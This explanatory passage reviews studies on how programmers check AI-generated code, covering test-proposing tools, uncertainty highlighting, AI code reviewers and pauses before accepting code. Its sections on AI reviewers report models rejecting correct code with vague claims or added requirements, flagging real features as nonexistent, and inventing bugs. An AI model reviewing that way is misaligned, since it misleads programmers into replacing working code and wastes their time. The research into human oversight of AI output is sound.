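A programmer with a live display still has to think of the right input. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder, a tool that proposes inputs. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a function and several tests, then runs every test on every version. For each test, it counts the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then ranks the test by the smaller count divided by the larger.

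A test scores 2/3 if two of five versions pass it and three fail, and 0 if all five pass. The tool asks the user about the highest-scoring test. Suppose someone wants a function that accepts exactly two lowercase words joined by an underscore. The tool might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, the tool discards every version that accepts it.

In the pair-counting task, two versions of the code might disagree about "tatagag", in which "ta" and "ag" each appear twice. If the model had written a test with that string, the tool could prompt the user to check whether "ta" is the right answer. The user would then have to think about ties, even if they hadn't thought to test them.

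Fifteen programmers from industry and universities tried three versions of the assistant. In each task, they had to find the one correct function among five. The other four were incorrect ones that GPT-3.5 had written. One version only showed all five. Another first asked the user to judge two proposed tests, and the third gave the inputs from those tests and asked the user for the expected outputs.

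| | No tests | Judging proposed tests | Supplying the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. The averages are consistent with 6 correct choices out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, which would mean that participants did not use the three assistants equally often, although the researchers had planned that they would. Some of the improvement was automatic, because judging the tests correctly removed one or two wrong functions from the list.

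In one task, three people using the plain assistant without the tool each chose a different wrong function. One had not run any of the functions. The other two had written tests, but none that exposed the fault. A faster way to run code would not have helped those two, because they had not tried an input that revealed the error.

Proposed tests can also mislead users. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer agreed with it. When the tool left the answer blank, half the participants said 3. If the tool had proposed 3, some of them might have agreed. In another task, both proposed answers were wrong, and everyone who judged them noticed. But when a user approves a wrong answer, the tool discards all the correct functions.

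With TiCoder, a programmer can find an error that needs a well-chosen test by answering a yes-or-no question. It can't distinguish between versions of the code based on the same misreading of the request, which coding agents sometimes produce when they try a task repeatedly. It also catches few security problems unless someone writes a test that imitates an attacker.

Some researchers prefer tools that leave writing tests to the programmer. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared general-purpose AI assistance with a tutor that recommends what to test but writes no tests. With the tutor, the 18 novice participants were more likely to run their tests and inspect the results, and they spent longer on the tests. With general-purpose AI, they produced more tests, usually covered more of the code, and rated the help more highly. Most differences in test quality were not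 significant.

### Highlighting doubtful code

When a language model writes code, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, such as a name or a symbol. An editor could highlight the tokens the model found unlikely, much as a spell checker underlines a word. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens a programmer would probably change.

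Thirty employees of a large technology company corrected three short Python programs written by Codex. Each participant saw one program without highlights, one with unlikely tokens highlighted, and one with probable edits highlighted. They had ten minutes per program and could run a set of unit tests at any time.

| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Probable edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
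| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

People finished faster with probable edits highlighted than with unlikely tokens highlighted (p = 0.003). The advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145). The time limit makes all these comparisons harder to interpret, because 44% of participants reached it with probable edits highlighted and 70% reached it in each of the other two conditions.

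Unlikely tokens are often correct. For example, when the model names a new variable, it has many reasonable choices, so each has a low probability. The first method therefore highlighted correct words such as `class` and `return`. One participant said of these highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it." A wrong token can also have a high probability if it looks typical.

For the second method, the researchers had asked six other programmers per program to correct the same code with the help of unit tests, and they highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The highlights were therefore close to an answer key for these programs. A real tool would not have this advantage, because it would have to predict edits in code that nobody had corrected yet.

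Even so, participants left 54% of those same tokens unchanged without highlights, compared with 35% when the editor highlighted them, so part of the difficulty was finding where to edit.

One of the programs was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an unwanted 0 to every result. Deleting the highlighted 0 made the program pass all the unit tests, but it still failed on an unusual input that the tests did not cover. Eight of the 30 participants submitted it with this remaining bug, in similar proportions with and without highlights. Those who saw the probable edits highlighted submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights. The researchers counted all eight submissions as fully correct because they measured accuracy with the same unit tests.

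Highlights take little time to read and can make an overlooked mistake obvious. They are less useful when the mistake is an omission. The faulty pair-counting function lacks the word `sorted`, which an editor can't highlight because it isn't there. The editor could mark `counts` instead, but the programmer would still have to work out what was wrong. Participants in the experiment similarly complained that highlights did not show them whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

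Software developers want such marks for larger changes too. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, 43 practitioners watched an animation of a design that rates the risk of each line and file, and 63% expected it to reduce their effort. But they did not review any code with it, and lower effort helps only if the lines marked as safe contain no errors.

### AI systems that review code

An AI reviewer describes possible errors in code instead of marking lines. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. Paid reviewers planted subtle faults in ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention.

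Other reviewers from the same pool looked for the faults. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted faults than these reviewers did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, for example of particular libraries, which the time and manuals available did not make up for.

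In a comment on the folder task from Perry and colleagues' security experiment, CriticGPT flagged checking only the start of a file's path as insecure and suggested a safer function. The comment could alert a programmer to a fault that ordinary use would probably never reveal.

CriticGPT also reported far more nonexistent bugs than the human reviewers did. People who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so CriticGPT found many of the bugs and the people removed some of its mistakes. The experiments used short pieces of code, and planted bugs can differ from those a model produces naturally.

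In more recent tests, models that review code still reject correct solutions. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming problems. The models had to judge whether each solution was correct from the problem description and the code, without running anything. They answered only yes or no in the simplest version of the test, while the fullest version also required them to explain a rejection and repair the code.

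The next table applies some of their results to the earlier example of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. The model figures come from HumanEval, one of the three problem sets. The first row uses results from Kaufman and Murali's experiment on machine-written assertions, so it gives context but isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Share of rejections that are justified |
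|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging assertions | 10 | 21 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no only | 20 | 21 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and repair | 20 | 59 | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and repair | 20 | 29 | 41% |

On these problems the models caught nearly every faulty solution, but asking GPT-4o for more detail made it reject most of the correct ones too. Asking for an explanation and a repair made most of the models reject more correct solutions. The effect of asking for an explanation alone varied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval solutions when asked for one. The models did worse on other problem sets. On one set of classic algorithms, Mistral's model accepted 40% of the faulty solutions when it gave only a verdict.

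These models are no longer current, and their training data may have included these widely published problems. A new chatbot may reject correct code at a different rate, and it may miss more faults in unfamiliar code.

### One reviewer or two

A model that misread a request when it wrote the code may misread it again in a review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Various models then reviewed this material.

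One review by the same Claude model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by the Claude model matched 64 (42.7%, p = 0.006). Each figure is the highest among the combinations of sessions Song tried for that pairing. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

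The reviewers also found some kinds of error more easily than others, as measured by the share of each kind that a single review found across all 30 texts.

| Planted error | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency within the text | 37% | 53% |
| Context not taken into account | 13% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
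| Missing functionality | 19% | 21% |

Reviewers found errors visible in the text more easily than most errors of omission, so a second reviewer does not remove the need to check the code against what the user asked for.

The figures are rough. A program matched comments to errors, and a comment could count as a match just by naming the right line. The program compared keywords in Korean, although many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song could not check some records of Claude's reviews against the original output. Only a third of the texts were code, and on those a single review by Claude found about 37% of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found about 40%.

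### A review is also an answer to check

About 70% of the comments in Song's Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews matched no planted error. Some may have described other, genuine faults, but a programmer would still have had to check them. In at least 136 cases, a reviewing model appears to have flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A programmer who believed such a comment might replace working code.

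Reading a review can therefore take as long as checking the code, unless its comments are easy to test. Compare two comments on the pair-counting function:

- "The tie-breaking logic may not meet the stated requirement."
- "For 'tatagag', the function returns 'ta' and should return 'ag'."

The programmer has to reread the code to check the first. Running the code can confirm or refute the second in a few seconds. Jin and Chen found that in 48% of false rejections, the model's main reason was a broad claim of faulty logic, often without a testable example. In another 14%, the model added a requirement missing from the description. To filter out bad rejections, they propose running the original code and the model's repaired version on the same tests, so that the decision depends on what the code does rather than on how convincing the explanation sounds.

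A review that reports no problems is harder to test because there is no specific input to try. If a programmer skips the remaining checks because of it, every error the reviewer missed stays hidden. With Song's best combination, that would be 65 of the 150 planted errors, some of which a simple test might have exposed.

### Links to documentation

A link to the right paragraph of the documentation can shorten the slowest check a programmer regularly skips. In the earlier example, a programmer thinks one answer in twenty is wrong, and reading the documentation takes ten minutes but saves only 2.4 minutes on average. If the link cut the reading time to two minutes, the check would save more time than it takes.

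The evidence comes from tasks other than coding, so applying it to code is a prediction. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones. But links to sources help only people who open them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people shown answers without hedges usually followed the wrong ones, even though these included links to sources.

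The link must also lead to the relevant rule. The entry for `round()` would expose the false claim about rounding halves up, but a general page about dictionaries would not expose the tie error in the pair-counting function. For the shop's delivery discount, the link would have to lead to the shop's own terms.

### Warnings and pauses before accepting

A tool can easily display a warning that code is AI-generated. In the eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues, people repaired more errors when they knew that Copilot had written the code. Such a warning can make people look harder, but it doesn't show them which check to make.

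A stronger method, called a *cognitive forcing function*, makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one, and aviation. Before a programmer accepts generated code, a code editor could similarly ask for an input that might break it.

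*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which interruptions that prompted people to think reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Explanations did not reduce it. The experiment did not involve code, but it suggests that some people accept wrong answers they could have caught if they had stopped to think. This supports the view that people miss errors partly through inattention, and not only because checking takes time.

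The interruptions that worked best also tended to frustrate people most. The book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that programmers who see the same question many times a day may learn to type anything to dismiss it. The guide also points out that a forced pause can backfire when the deadline stays the same, because it leaves less time for the cases that matter most. It therefore makes more sense to interrupt someone before a change to payment code than before a change to a button's color.

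Pausing also doesn't give programmers knowledge they lack. A programmer who stops to ask what might break the pair-counting function may think only of "banana", which doesn't expose the tie error, and still accept the code.
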